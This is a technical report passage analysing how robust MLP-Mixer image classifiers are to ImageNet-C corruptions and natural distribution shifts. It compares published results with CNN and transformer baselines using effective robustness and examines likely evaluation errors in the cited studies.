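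Some researchers also report the plain average of the error rates. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, gives both figures and notes that researchers use slightly different image pipelines for ImageNet-C. Small differences between papers' results may therefore come from the images.

### Why a low mCE is not effective robustness

The formula for mCE doesn't include clean accuracy, so a model can lower its mCE just by becoming a better classifier overall. ResNet-50 has a much lower mCE than AlexNet (76.7% compared with 100%), but its clean accuracy is also much higher (76.1% compared with 56.5%).

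To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from each corrupted error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } \mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)} .$$

By this measure, ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, so it loses slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from higher clean accuracy.

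Relative mCE compares a model's drop in accuracy with AlexNet's, so it doesn't measure effective robustness either. That requires comparing the model with a line fitted to baseline models, and none of the three Mixer studies fitted one.

### A Mixer ahead of ResNet-50

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) report the result most favourable to Mixers in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, which tested eight publicly available models. The Mixers were trained only on ImageNet-1k, and their clean accuracies are within 0.03 points of those Tolstikhin and colleagues published for training from scratch. The ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Two of the four ResNets are semi-weakly supervised (SWSL) models, which were first trained on about a billion hashtagged Instagram images.

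| Model | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | None | 76.47 | 47.00 | 67.35 |
| Mixer-L/16 | None | 71.77 | 40.47 | 75.84 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.13 | 39.17 | 76.70 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 69.76 | 32.92 | 84.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 81.43 | 58.85 | 51.98 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 82.89 | 64.11 | 45.46 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | Instagram | 81.18 | 52.03 | 60.49 |
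| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | Instagram | 73.29 | 37.84 | 78.30 |

Benz and colleagues concluded that ViTs and Mixers tend to be more robust to corruptions than CNNs of comparable clean accuracy. For Mixers, they cite Mixer-B/16, which is 7.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, although the two models' clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. Mixer-L/16 also beats the SWSL ResNet-18 on corrupted images, even though its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower.

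However, ResNet-50 is an unusually weak representative of CNNs at this level. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already measured ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161, two CNNs that combine features more extensively within the network. Both have 77.1% clean accuracy, and their mCEs are 68.2% and 66.4%. Mixer-B/16's mCE of 67.35% falls between them, so its advantage over ResNet-50 doesn't extend to CNNs in general.

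The Mixers can be compared with a rough baseline line fitted to standard CNNs. Hendrycks and Dietterich report clean error and mCE for 13 of these, from AlexNet and SqueezeNet to ResNeXt-101. For the four ResNets that Benz and colleagues tested, the raw corrupted error is always close to 0.793 times the mCE, so the same factor can be used to estimate the other CNNs' accuracies from their mCEs. On the logit scale, the line through the 13 CNNs has a slope of 1.41, an intercept of −1.95 and an $R^2$ of 0.90. The table shows how far some of the CNNs and both Mixers are from this line (own calculation).

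| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-L/16 | 71.8 | 40.5 | +5.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 35.3 | −3.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 41.8 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.2 | −2.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 76.5 | 47.0 | +4.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 47.3 | +3.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.1 | 45.9 | +2.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0 | 50.7 | +2.9 |

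Both Mixers are above the line, but the CNNs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Almost none of this scatter is sampling error, because every corrupted set has 50,000 images. If the line is fitted without AlexNet, SqueezeNet and the three VGG networks, effective robustness falls to +2.7 for Mixer-B/16 and +4.9 for Mixer-L/16. The Mixer-L/16 value is less reliable, because ResNet-18 is then the only CNN below 74% clean accuracy.

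The line also shows how mCE can give the wrong ranking. The SWSL ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than Mixer-B/16, 60.49% against 67.35%, but its effective robustness is about −0.6 points, compared with +4.3 for the Mixer. Its better mCE comes from its higher clean accuracy. (At 81.2%, the ResNet is slightly outside the range of the baseline CNNs, so its value involves some extrapolation.)

Even if the Mixers are a few points above the line, the cause could be their training rather than their architecture. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained them on ImageNet-1k with RandAugment, which applies random image operations, including changes in contrast and brightness, and with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also used dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training. Augmentation can have a large effect on corruption error without any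 change in architecture. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary images and images repainted in the styles of artworks lowers its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. That drop is about four-fifths of the gap between the ordinary ResNet-50 and Mixer-B/16.

Size is another possible cause. Mixer-B/16 has 59 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. In the CNN results, replacing DenseNet-121 with the larger DenseNet-161 raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowers mCE by 7.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that greater capacity and redundancy make large networks more stable on corrupted inputs. But size alone is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Morrison and colleagues found no relation between parameter count and corruption error among their twenty models.

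The ViTs' large lead over the Mixers is even harder to attribute to architecture, because only the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Benz and colleagues also had ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, including a ViT-B/16 with 76.7% clean accuracy, almost the same as Mixer-B/16. They used these models in their adversarial attack experiments but left them out of the corruption table. A large pretraining set does not always help, however, since the SWSL ResNets were pretrained on a billion images and are still almost exactly on the CNN line.

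### A tie that depends on clean accuracy

Morrison and colleagues tested two Mixers, both from timm, a public library of trained image models. Mixer-B and ResNet-50 had the same corruption error, 65.54%, while Mixer-L did worse, at 69.65%. The researchers concluded that Mixers perform much like CNNs on corrupted images.

Their error measure isn't comparable with the standard mCE. They used only severities 2 and 5, and they didn't divide by AlexNet's errors because they considered Mixers and transformers too different from CNNs. Their formula has a minus sign between the two errors and their text describes a sum, but the published values make sense only as averages. ResNet-50's ordinary corrupted error is 60.8%, so its reported 65.54% couldn't plausibly be the sum or the difference of its errors at severities 2 and 5.

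Mixer-B reached this tie with a lower clean accuracy, 72.53% compared with 76.02% for ResNet-50. On the CNN line, that gap corresponds to about six points of corrupted accuracy (own calculation, using the line for all five severities), so Mixer-B's effective robustness is about six points higher. Benz and colleagues' results put Mixer-B/16 7.2 points above ResNet-50 in effective robustness. The two studies therefore roughly agree on this measure, although their headline conclusions are opposite.

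The low clean accuracy is suspicious, however. Morrison and colleagues report lower accuracy than Benz and colleagues for Mixer-B (by 3.9 points), Mixer-L (3.5) and the two ViTs (5.7 and 3.7), but the two groups' figures for ResNet-50 differ by only 0.1 points. Morrison and colleagues' results for DeiT-B (a ViT with a training recipe designed for ImageNet-1k) and Swin-S (a transformer that computes attention within shifting windows) also agree closely with those in *CycleMLP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021). Something specific to the two ViTs and the Mixers therefore seems to have gone wrong.

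Different weights are unlikely to explain the Mixer results. Mixer-B beats Mixer-L by 4.3 points in these results, similar to the 4.7-point gap when the models are trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, Mixer-L does better.

Input normalisation is a more plausible cause. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean from the pixel values and divides the result by a fixed spread. One common convention uses the mean and spread of the ImageNet pixels, while another maps all values to the range from −1 to 1. If a network trained with the second convention receives images prepared with the first, its inputs are spread about 2.2 times too widely, which amounts to raising the contrast of every image. Using a single pipeline for all twenty models would hurt some families but not others, which is the pattern in the clean accuracies. But Morrison and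 colleagues don't describe their normalisation, and another preprocessing mismatch could produce the same pattern, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Such a mistake lowers accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, and its effect on effective robustness depends on the relative size of the two drops. When Mixer-B's clean accuracy falls from 76.47% to 72.53%, its predicted corrupted accuracy falls from 42.7% to 35.7%. If the mistake also lowered actual corrupted accuracy by 3.9 points, effective robustness would rise from +4.3 to +7.3, even though the model had become worse on every test. If it lowered corrupted accuracy by ten points, effective robustness would fall to +1.3.

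The published figures allow a rough estimate of the preprocessing mistake's effect. The error on severities 2 and 5 is higher than the average over all five severities that Benz and colleagues report, by 4.7 points for ResNet-50 and 12.5 points for Mixer-B. If the harsher severities account for 4.7 points in both models, the mistake added about 7.8 points to the Mixer's error on corrupted images and left its effective robustness at about +3.4. In that case, it mostly moved Mixer-B down along the line. However, the severities need not affect both models equally, and Morrison and colleagues seem to have included the four extra corruptions in their average.

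Morrison and colleagues' claim that transformers are inherently more robust than Mixers also depends on the clean accuracy they reported for Mixer-B. The transformer closest to it in clean accuracy is DeiT-tiny, at 71.92% with only five million parameters. DeiT-tiny's error on corrupted images is 60.08%, 5.5 points lower than Mixer-B's. But if Mixer-B's proper clean accuracy is about 76.5%, the two models are not matched. They also observed that models relying more on shape than on texture tend to have lower corruption error, but Mixer-B relied on shape more than ResNet-50 did and only tied with it on that measure.

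### A higher error in the CycleMLP comparison

Chen and colleagues, who designed CycleMLP, an MLP-based network that handles images of any size, published the least favourable result for a Mixer. They report an mCE of 78.8% for "MLP-Mixer", compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50, 66.0% for ResMLP-12 (another network that mixes whole images without attention) and 54.6% for DeiT-S.

A difference in measure can't explain the conflict with Benz and colleagues, because both groups used the standard mCE and have the same value for ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues don't state the size of their Mixer or the source of its weights in the robustness comparison, and their 78.8% matches neither the 67.35% for Mixer-B/16 nor the 75.84% for Mixer-L/16. An mCE of 78.8% corresponds to a corrupted accuracy of about 38%, which is nearly five points below the CNN line if the model was Mixer-B/16 but three to four points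 above it if the model was Mixer-L/16. The sign of its effective robustness therefore depends on the unreported model size.

A preprocessing mistake is possible here too. If the 7.8-point loss estimated for Morrison and colleagues' results applied to Benz and colleagues' Mixer-B/16, its mCE would be about 77%, close to the CycleMLP figure. The match may be a coincidence, and a different version of the corrupted images could also have contributed.

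Judging by the other MLP-based networks in the comparison, a high corruption error probably does not come with every network of this kind. ResMLP-S12, presumably the same model as ResMLP-12, has 76.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as Mixer-B/16. Its mCE of 66.0% is also close to those of DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-50 and, as measured by Benz and colleagues, Mixer-B/16. All four networks have around 77% clean accuracy and mCEs between 66% and 68%. ResNet-50 is the exception at this level of clean accuracy.

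Models with similar clean accuracy can still differ in how well they handle corrupted images. CycleMLP-S and Swin-S have clean accuracies of 82.9% and 83.0%, and Chen and colleagues trained CycleMLP mostly with settings from DeiT and Swin. Yet CycleMLP-S has an mCE of 53.7%, compared with 62.0% for Swin-S. Architecture may explain part of that gap, but the result provides little evidence about weak priors, because CycleMLP samples positions from a local window and so assumes more about images than a Mixer does.

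### Differences between corruption types

Chen and colleagues also give the error for each corruption, again as a percentage of AlexNet's.

| Corruption | MLP-Mixer | ResNet-50 | ResMLP-12 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80.9 | 79.8 | 57.6 | 46.3 |
| Shot noise | 82.6 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 47.7 |
| Impulse noise | 84.2 | 82.6 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| Defocus blur | 86.9 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 61.6 |
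| Glass blur | 92.1 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 71.9 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 78.0 | 67.9 | 57.9 |
| Zoom blur | 93.6 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 71.9 |
| Snow | 78.3 | 77.8 | 61.4 | 49.9 |
| Frost | 67.4 | 74.8 | 57.8 | 46.2 |
| Fog | 64.6 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 46.0 |
| Brightness | 59.5 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Contrast | 57.1 | 71.4 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 90.5 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Pixelation | 72.7 | 76.9 | 72.9 | 59.1 |
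| JPEG compression | 92.2 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 60.4 |

The Mixer and ResNet-50 differ by only 2.1 points in mCE, but by much more on some individual corruptions. The Mixer's error is higher by 15.4 points on JPEG compression, 13.7 on zoom blur, 12.2 on defocus blur and 5.8 on elastic distortion. It is lower by 14.3 points on contrast and 7.4 on frost, and the two models are almost equal on all three kinds of noise.

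The Mixer's weak prior does not seem to explain its trouble with blur, distortion and compression, even though all of them disturb local detail. ResMLP-12 also mixes information across the whole image with weights that are the same for every input, and it beats ResNet-50 on all four of these corruptions. The Mixer's low error on contrast probably has more to do with training. ResMLP-12, DeiT-S, Swin-S and CycleMLP-S also have contrast errors well below ResNet-50's, and random contrast changes are a standard part of modern augmentation.

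Benz and colleagues also tested models on images from which they had removed fine detail with a low-pass filter, which is a form of blurring. The CNNs' accuracy fell more sharply than that of the Mixers and ViTs, and at intermediate filter settings the Mixers' accuracy fell more sharply than the ViTs'. But in the CycleMLP comparison, the Mixer has clearly higher errors than ResNet-50 on zoom and defocus blur. The two tests used different images and kinds of blur, but their conflicting results are a reason not to treat weakness on blur as a property of Mixers. Benz and colleagues published their results for individual corruptions only as a chart, though they note in the text that the ViTs' advantage was greater on zoom blur and snow than on corruptions such as Gaussian noise.

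### Later benchmarks

Later benchmarks tested more models with better measures, but they don't necessarily include Mixers. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 models, which they describe as CNNs and transformers, on ImageNet-C and other shifted datasets. They found that pretraining on larger datasets significantly improves accuracy under non-adversarial shifts, which is another reason to suspect that ImageNet-21k contributed to the ViTs' lead over the Mixers in Benz and colleagues' results.

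Liu and colleagues also criticise comparisons at a single level of difficulty. They attribute contradictory findings about the adversarial robustness of transformers and CNNs to differences in attack strength. For corruptions, they therefore plot accuracy against severity as well as reporting mCE. Such curves for a Mixer and a ResNet-50 could show whether severities 2 and 5 put the Mixer at a disadvantage, which can't be determined from the published averages.

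## Mixers on naturally shifted images

Effective robustness on corrupted images is a poor predictor of effective robustness on new photographs, so Mixers need separate tests under natural distribution shift. The five test sets commonly used for ImageNet classifiers differ in how their images were collected and in how closely ordinary models' accuracy on them follows a linear trend with ImageNet accuracy.

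### The five test sets

**ImageNetV2** is a set of new test photographs covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its creators followed ImageNet's original collection and labelling procedure as closely as they could. It has three versions, each with 10,000 images. Liu and colleagues, like most researchers, use the "matched-frequency" version, in which human labellers agreed with the class label about as often as they did for the original test images.

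**ObjectNet** has 50,000 photographs of household objects, taken by people in their own homes. Their instructions randomly varied the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint, so a chair may be lying on its side on a bed. Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet.

**ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, graphics and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

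**ImageNet-Sketch** contains about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues list it among the synthetic datasets, but it counts as a natural shift here because the sketches were found on the web, not made by editing photographs.

**ImageNet-A** has 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 classes. Its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Liu and colleagues tested 24 CNNs and transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k, with clean accuracies from 69.6% (VGG-13) to 84.3% (ConvNeXt-L, a recent CNN that borrows design choices from transformers). These models can serve as a baseline, and the table describes the line fitted to their accuracies on the logit scale for each test set (own calculation). The last column gives the models' standard deviation around the line, converted to percentage points at 76.4% clean accuracy, the accuracy of a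 Mixer-B/16 trained from scratch.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Slope | $R^2$ | Scatter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | 1.31 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 4.80 | 0.64 | 5.1 |

The lines are only approximate for the three test sets with fewer classes, because Liu and colleagues report clean accuracy for all 1,000 classes together. They still allow a reasonable prediction for four of the five sets, but not for ImageNet-A.

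### Why ImageNet-A favours models unlike ResNet-50

ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on ImageNet-A in Liu and colleagues' tests. VGG-16 scores 2.8%, although its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. ResNet-101, whose clean accuracy is only 1.4 points higher than ResNet-50's, scores 5.1%. ResNet-50 scores so low because the dataset's creators removed the photographs it got right, not because it is uniquely bad at recognising difficult ones.

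The effect on another model depends on how many mistakes it shares with ResNet-50. Suppose that, in the pool of photographs before filtering, the other model classifies a share $a$ correctly, ResNet-50 classifies a share $r$ correctly, and both are right on a share $b$. After the filtering, the other model's accuracy is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-r}.$$

For ResNet-50 itself, $a = b$ and the result is zero. In a hypothetical example, two models are each right on 60% of the pool, the same as ResNet-50. The first model and ResNet-50 are both right on 57% of the pool, so the first model's accuracy after filtering is 0.03/0.40, or 7.5%. The second model and ResNet-50 are both right on 54%, so the second model's accuracy is 15%. The two models are equally accurate on the unfiltered photographs, but the second appears twice as robust because its mistakes are less like ResNet-50's.

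Something similar may explain why ViTs do well on ImageNet-A. ViT-B, trained only on ImageNet-1k, scores 11.4% on ImageNet-A, more than twice ResNet-101's score, although its clean accuracy is lower (75.8% versus 77.3%). Differences in training recipe could also contribute.

The bend that Taori and colleagues found near ResNet-50's clean accuracy has the same cause. Models no better than ResNet-50 can recognise few of the remaining photographs, while much better models can recognise many. Among the CNNs other than ResNet-50, each extra point of clean accuracy adds about 0.3 points on ImageNet-A between VGG-13 and DenseNet-161 (77.4% clean accuracy), and 5.3 points between DenseNet-161 and ConvNeXt-L. On the logit scale, the slope still triples from 1.9 to 5.9 (own calculations).

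A Mixer trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k is close to this bend, where the baseline is least reliable. Rahman and Lee (2023) tested 58 models in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* and report that an MLP-Mixer with 76.44% clean accuracy scored 5.79% on ImageNet-A. That is 5.7 points more than ResNet-50 scored in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it is not evidence of robustness, because almost any network would beat ResNet-50 there. With wider baselines, the result depends on which models they include (own calculation).

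| Baseline models | Predicted accuracy (%) | Mixer's effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 5.6 | +0.2 |
| All except ResNet-50 | 7.1 | −1.3 |
| The 12 CNNs other than ResNet-50 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| The 11 transformers | 12.5 | −6.7 |

Leaving a single model out of the baseline fit moves the Mixer from just above the fitted line to just below it and raises the $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.87. The sampling error of the Mixer's score is only about 0.3 points, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the baseline fit.

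The Mixer's rank on different test sets shows more directly that ImageNet-A makes it look better relative to CNNs. Rahman and Lee write that its ImageNet-A score is lower than those of most CNNs and transformers, but in their results it beats 19 of the 29 CNNs. It beats only four of them on ImageNet-R and five on ImageNet-Sketch (own count). The ImageNet-A results alone would suggest that the Mixer handles difficult photographs better than a typical CNN.

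The Mixer, however, does not seem to share the ViTs' advantage. DeiT-tiny, which has only about 72% clean accuracy, scores 7.2% on ImageNet-A in results published by the PyTorch Image Models library (timm), according to a user's report on GitHub. If a different architecture were enough to avoid a ResNet-50's mistakes, the Mixer should do at least as well as this much weaker transformer. The Mixer's lower score, if sound, gives some reason to think that weak priors alone don't produce unusual mistakes.

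### A Mixer on renditions and sketches

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have no such filter, so effective robustness (ER) is easier to interpret there. The next table compares Rahman and Lee's Mixer with models of similar clean accuracy from Liu and colleagues' tests. The ER values are this report's own calculations, using the lines through all 24 baseline models.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ER (points) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ER (points) |
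|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 76.4 | 32.8 | −2.8 | 19.3 | −4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 35.4 | +0.7 | 23.0 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.4 | 39.6 | +2.5 | 28.1 | +2.7 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 30.4 | −2.1 | 19.9 | −1.6 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 32.8 | −1.8 | 23.7 | +0.5 |

On ImageNet-R, the Mixer is below the line by somewhat more than the usual scatter, and the two ViTs are not far from it. On ImageNet-Sketch, the Mixer is further below the line than any of the 24 baseline models, the lowest of which are two Swin transformers at −3.8 points. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the Mixer loses more accuracy on drawings than an ordinary model would. This result also contrasts with those on corruptions, where both Mixers in Benz and colleagues' tests were a few points above a line fitted to CNNs.

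The scores need checking before they can support such a conclusion, because some of Rahman and Lee's other results are clearly wrong. MobileViT has 78.4% clean accuracy in their tables but 0.11% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. At least one of the rows for TNT, a transformer, and TResNet, a CNN, must be a copying error, because their scores are identical to two decimal places on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of artificially stylised images.

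Some of the clean accuracies also seem to come from different versions of the models than the shifted accuracies do. Rahman and Lee list ConvNeXt with 87.8% clean accuracy, 35.8% on ImageNet-A, 51.7% on ImageNet-R and 38.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. The last three figures nearly match Liu and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k (36.6%, 51.3% and 38.2%), but that model has 83.8% clean accuracy. They list EdgeNeXt, a small hybrid of convolution and attention, with 71.2% clean accuracy and 37.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, as much as a ConvNeXt with 83% clean accuracy achieves. Rahman and Lee probably took the clean figures from the papers that introduced the models and measured only the shifted accuracies.

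They may have done the same for the Mixer. Their 76.44% is the published figure for a Mixer-B/16 trained from scratch. Tests of public weights gave slightly different values, 76.47% for Benz and colleagues and 76.68% for the MMClassification library, which hosts a converted copy of Tolstikhin and colleagues' Mixer-B/16. A difference of 0.2 points hardly matters, but it would matter if they had used a different checkpoint.

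Rahman and Lee say they used "pre-trained weights" for the Mixer but don't give its size or pretraining data. Their stated aim was a unified training setup, but they trained only a few of the 58 models themselves. Several versions of the Mixer weights were publicly available. The timm code for the Mixers of Tolstikhin and colleagues lists ready-made B/16 and L/16 classifiers, versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k that still have 21,843 output classes, and a B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of that dataset. The clean figure suggests that the Mixer was trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k but doesn't prove it.

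The apparent weakness on sketches disappears under either of two alternative assumptions. If the tested network was Mixer-L/16, its clean accuracy would be about 72.3%, and its effective robustness would be +3.1 points on ImageNet-R and +0.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. If Rahman and Lee tested Mixer-B/16 but fed it wrongly normalised images, the result would be nearly the same. The preprocessing mistake suspected in Morrison and colleagues' study left Mixer-B with a clean accuracy of 72.5%, and at that accuracy the effective robustness would be +2.9 points on ImageNet-R and −0.1 on ImageNet-Sketch (own calculations).

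Mixers are unlikely to have a large positive effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, since no plausible clean accuracy produces one. However, these scores do not establish that Mixers are below the line on natural shifts.

### Scores from matched evaluations

The remedy is to measure clean and shifted accuracy on the same weights with the same code. The maintainers of the timm library do this for its models and publish the results as data files. Hugging Face's *Changelog* records that on 31 October 2025 the maintainers added a few new models to the files for ImageNet and its shifted variants, and verified the results with several versions of the software.

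Repeating such a test can give a badly wrong score even with shared weights. The GitHub user who quoted the score of 7.2% for DeiT-tiny got 0.16% when running the library's own test script, probably because the class numbers didn't match. ImageNet-A has 200 classes, and if the test software numbers them from 0 to 199 while the network uses its original 1,000 numbers, most correct answers count as wrong. A very low score on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R may therefore come from a numbering mistake rather than a fragile model.

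ResMLP, the other attention-free network that mixes information across the whole image, has also been tested on ImageNetV2. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Imagenet V2*, a leaderboard compiled from papers, lists accuracies of 66.0% for ResMLP-S12 and 69.8% for the deeper ResMLP-S24, but doesn't include their clean accuracies or pretraining data. It also lists 65.5% for a Mixer-B/8 trained with SAM. HyperAI's ImageNet-R leaderboard lists an error of 76.5% for the same model.

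The CycleMLP comparison reports 76.6% clean accuracy for ResMLP-S12. Together with the leaderboard's 66.0% on ImageNetV2, this gives an effective robustness of +1.7 points, more than twice the usual scatter. But the two scores may come from different weights. A ResMLP trained by distillation, or learning from the outputs of a stronger network, would have a higher clean accuracy. The baseline reaches 66.0% at a clean accuracy of 78.0%, so the whole effect would disappear if the leaderboard model's clean accuracy were 1.4 points higher. For ResMLP-S24, the effect would disappear at a clean accuracy of 81.1% (own calculations). Because models' ImageNetV2 scores usually lie so close to the baseline, mismatched scores can easily create an effect as large as the best gains Taori and colleagues found.

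gMLP, a third network of this kind, controls how information passes between patches by multiplying one half of the features by a mixed version of the other half. Neither Rahman and Lee nor Liu and colleagues tested it on the five datasets, and Liu and colleagues tested no MLP-based network at all.

### Changes of viewpoint and background

A network with a weak prior might have particular trouble when objects appear in unusual positions or surroundings, because it has to learn from examples what is built into convolution. ObjectNet tests this most directly. Liu and colleagues did not test a Mixer on it, but their ViT results provide indirect evidence. Trained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-B is 2.3 points below the ObjectNet line and ViT-L is 3.8 points below it, while ResNet-50 is 2.3 points above (own calculation). Both ViTs are also about two points below the line on ImageNetV2.

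The ViTs don't lag on ImageNet-V, which Liu and colleagues also used. It contains 10,000 images of 3D objects seen from viewpoints that an attack method chose to mislead classifiers. ViT-B scores 13.3% and ViT-L 13.4%, compared with 12.5% for ResNet-50, and all three have clean accuracies within 0.7 points of each other. If the weak prior made unfamiliar viewpoints especially hard, the ViTs should be behind here too. The ObjectNet result may have more to do with backgrounds, or with how poorly large ViTs train on a dataset of this size, as ViT-L has a lower clean accuracy than ViT-B despite having more than three times as many parameters. Neither finding necessarily applies to Mixers, which use no attention.

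### Mixers fine-tuned on new tasks

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tested Mixers under a much wider range of shifts. It fine-tuned nine pretrained architectures from timm on image datasets other than ImageNet and then tested them on related datasets with the same labels, instead of applying ImageNet classifiers to altered ImageNet classes. For example, a network fine-tuned on product photographs might have to recognise the same kinds of object in clip art.

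Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks across nine architectures, including a Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP. The study covers 36 datasets in ten groups, which form 172 pairs, each with one dataset for fine-tuning and another for testing under shift. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the augmentation, fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer, and used either the full dataset or as few as ten images per class.

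The table gives each architecture's average error. For each fine-tuning dataset, it uses the augmentation that worked best on that dataset's validation images. "In-distribution" means test images from the fine-tuning dataset, and "out-of-distribution" means images from the related datasets. The last column, calculated for this report, compares each model with a logit line through the six architectures that are not MLP-based.

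| Model | In-distribution error (%) | Out-of-distribution error (%) | Gap (points) | Distance from line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1 | 36.4 | 26.3 | −0.8 |
| Swin | 11.1 | 37.1 | 26.0 | +0.5 |
| ViT-B | 12.4 | 38.4 | 25.9 | +1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 40.6 | 28.3 | −0.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9 | 40.7 | 27.7 | +0.2 |
| ResMLP | 13.4 | 41.3 | 27.9 | +0.4 |
| gMLP | 14.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 | +1.4 |
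| Mixer | 14.2 | 42.5 | 28.2 | +0.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5 | 44.3 | 29.8 | −0.8 |

The Mixer has the second-highest error on both kinds of test. Its gap is almost identical to ResNet-50's, 28.2 points compared with 28.3, but their effective robustness differs because the expected gap depends on in-distribution accuracy. In this range of accuracies, each additional point in distribution goes with about 1.7 additional points out of distribution, so a more accurate model is expected to have a smaller gap. ResNet-50 is 1.8 points more accurate than the Mixer in distribution, and the line predicts a gap of 27.6 points for ResNet-50 and 28.8 for the Mixer. The Mixer therefore does slightly better than expected and ResNet-50 slightly worse.

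That difference is too small to count as an advantage for the Mixer. Wenzel and colleagues report a standard error of 0.8 points for each out-of-distribution average, and the line is fitted to only six models. Those averages also combine very different tasks, while effective robustness is properly measured on one pair of datasets at a time. Still, none of the three MLP-based networks is far from the average out-of-distribution accuracy that its in-distribution accuracy predicts, so at least on average, a weak prior had no large effect in either direction.

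The average may give some tasks too much weight. By this report's count, 90 of the 172 pairs come from SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of car interiors in which networks must recognise who or what is on the back seat. Each of its ten datasets shows a different car model. If every pair counts equally, this one synthetic task accounts for more than half the weight in the Mixer's average.

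### Four patterns instead of one line

When Wenzel and colleagues plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for each pair of datasets, they found four patterns:

- **A rising line.** Accuracy on one dataset closely predicts accuracy on the other. Nearly all pairs from DomainNet and Office-Home, which mix photographs with drawings, paintings and clip art, look like this. So do the satellite images of FMoW, the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam, and a set of microscope images.
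- **A vertical line.** Models with almost the same in-distribution accuracy, often close to 100%, differ widely out of distribution. This is typical of SVIRO and of Camelyon17, whose images show lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients.
- **A horizontal line near zero.** Models do poorly on the new dataset however well they did on the old one.
- **A shapeless cloud.** The two accuracies have almost no relation. Together with the horizontal line, this describes Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places.

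Effective robustness has a clear meaning only for the rising line. With a vertical line, a Mixer's effective robustness would be mostly luck. Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of architectures in such cases was largely random from pair to pair. They argue that the same architectures should come out on top for every pair if the in-distribution task were simply too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. The random order also counts against the idea that the Mixer's prior gives it a consistent advantage or disadvantage on such tasks.

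Wenzel and colleagues never found a trend in which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy under the shift. Teney and colleagues did find one on Camelyon17, and it was clearest among classifiers trained to rely on different features. Ordinary fine-tuning of different architectures, including Mixers, may not produce classifiers that vary as much.

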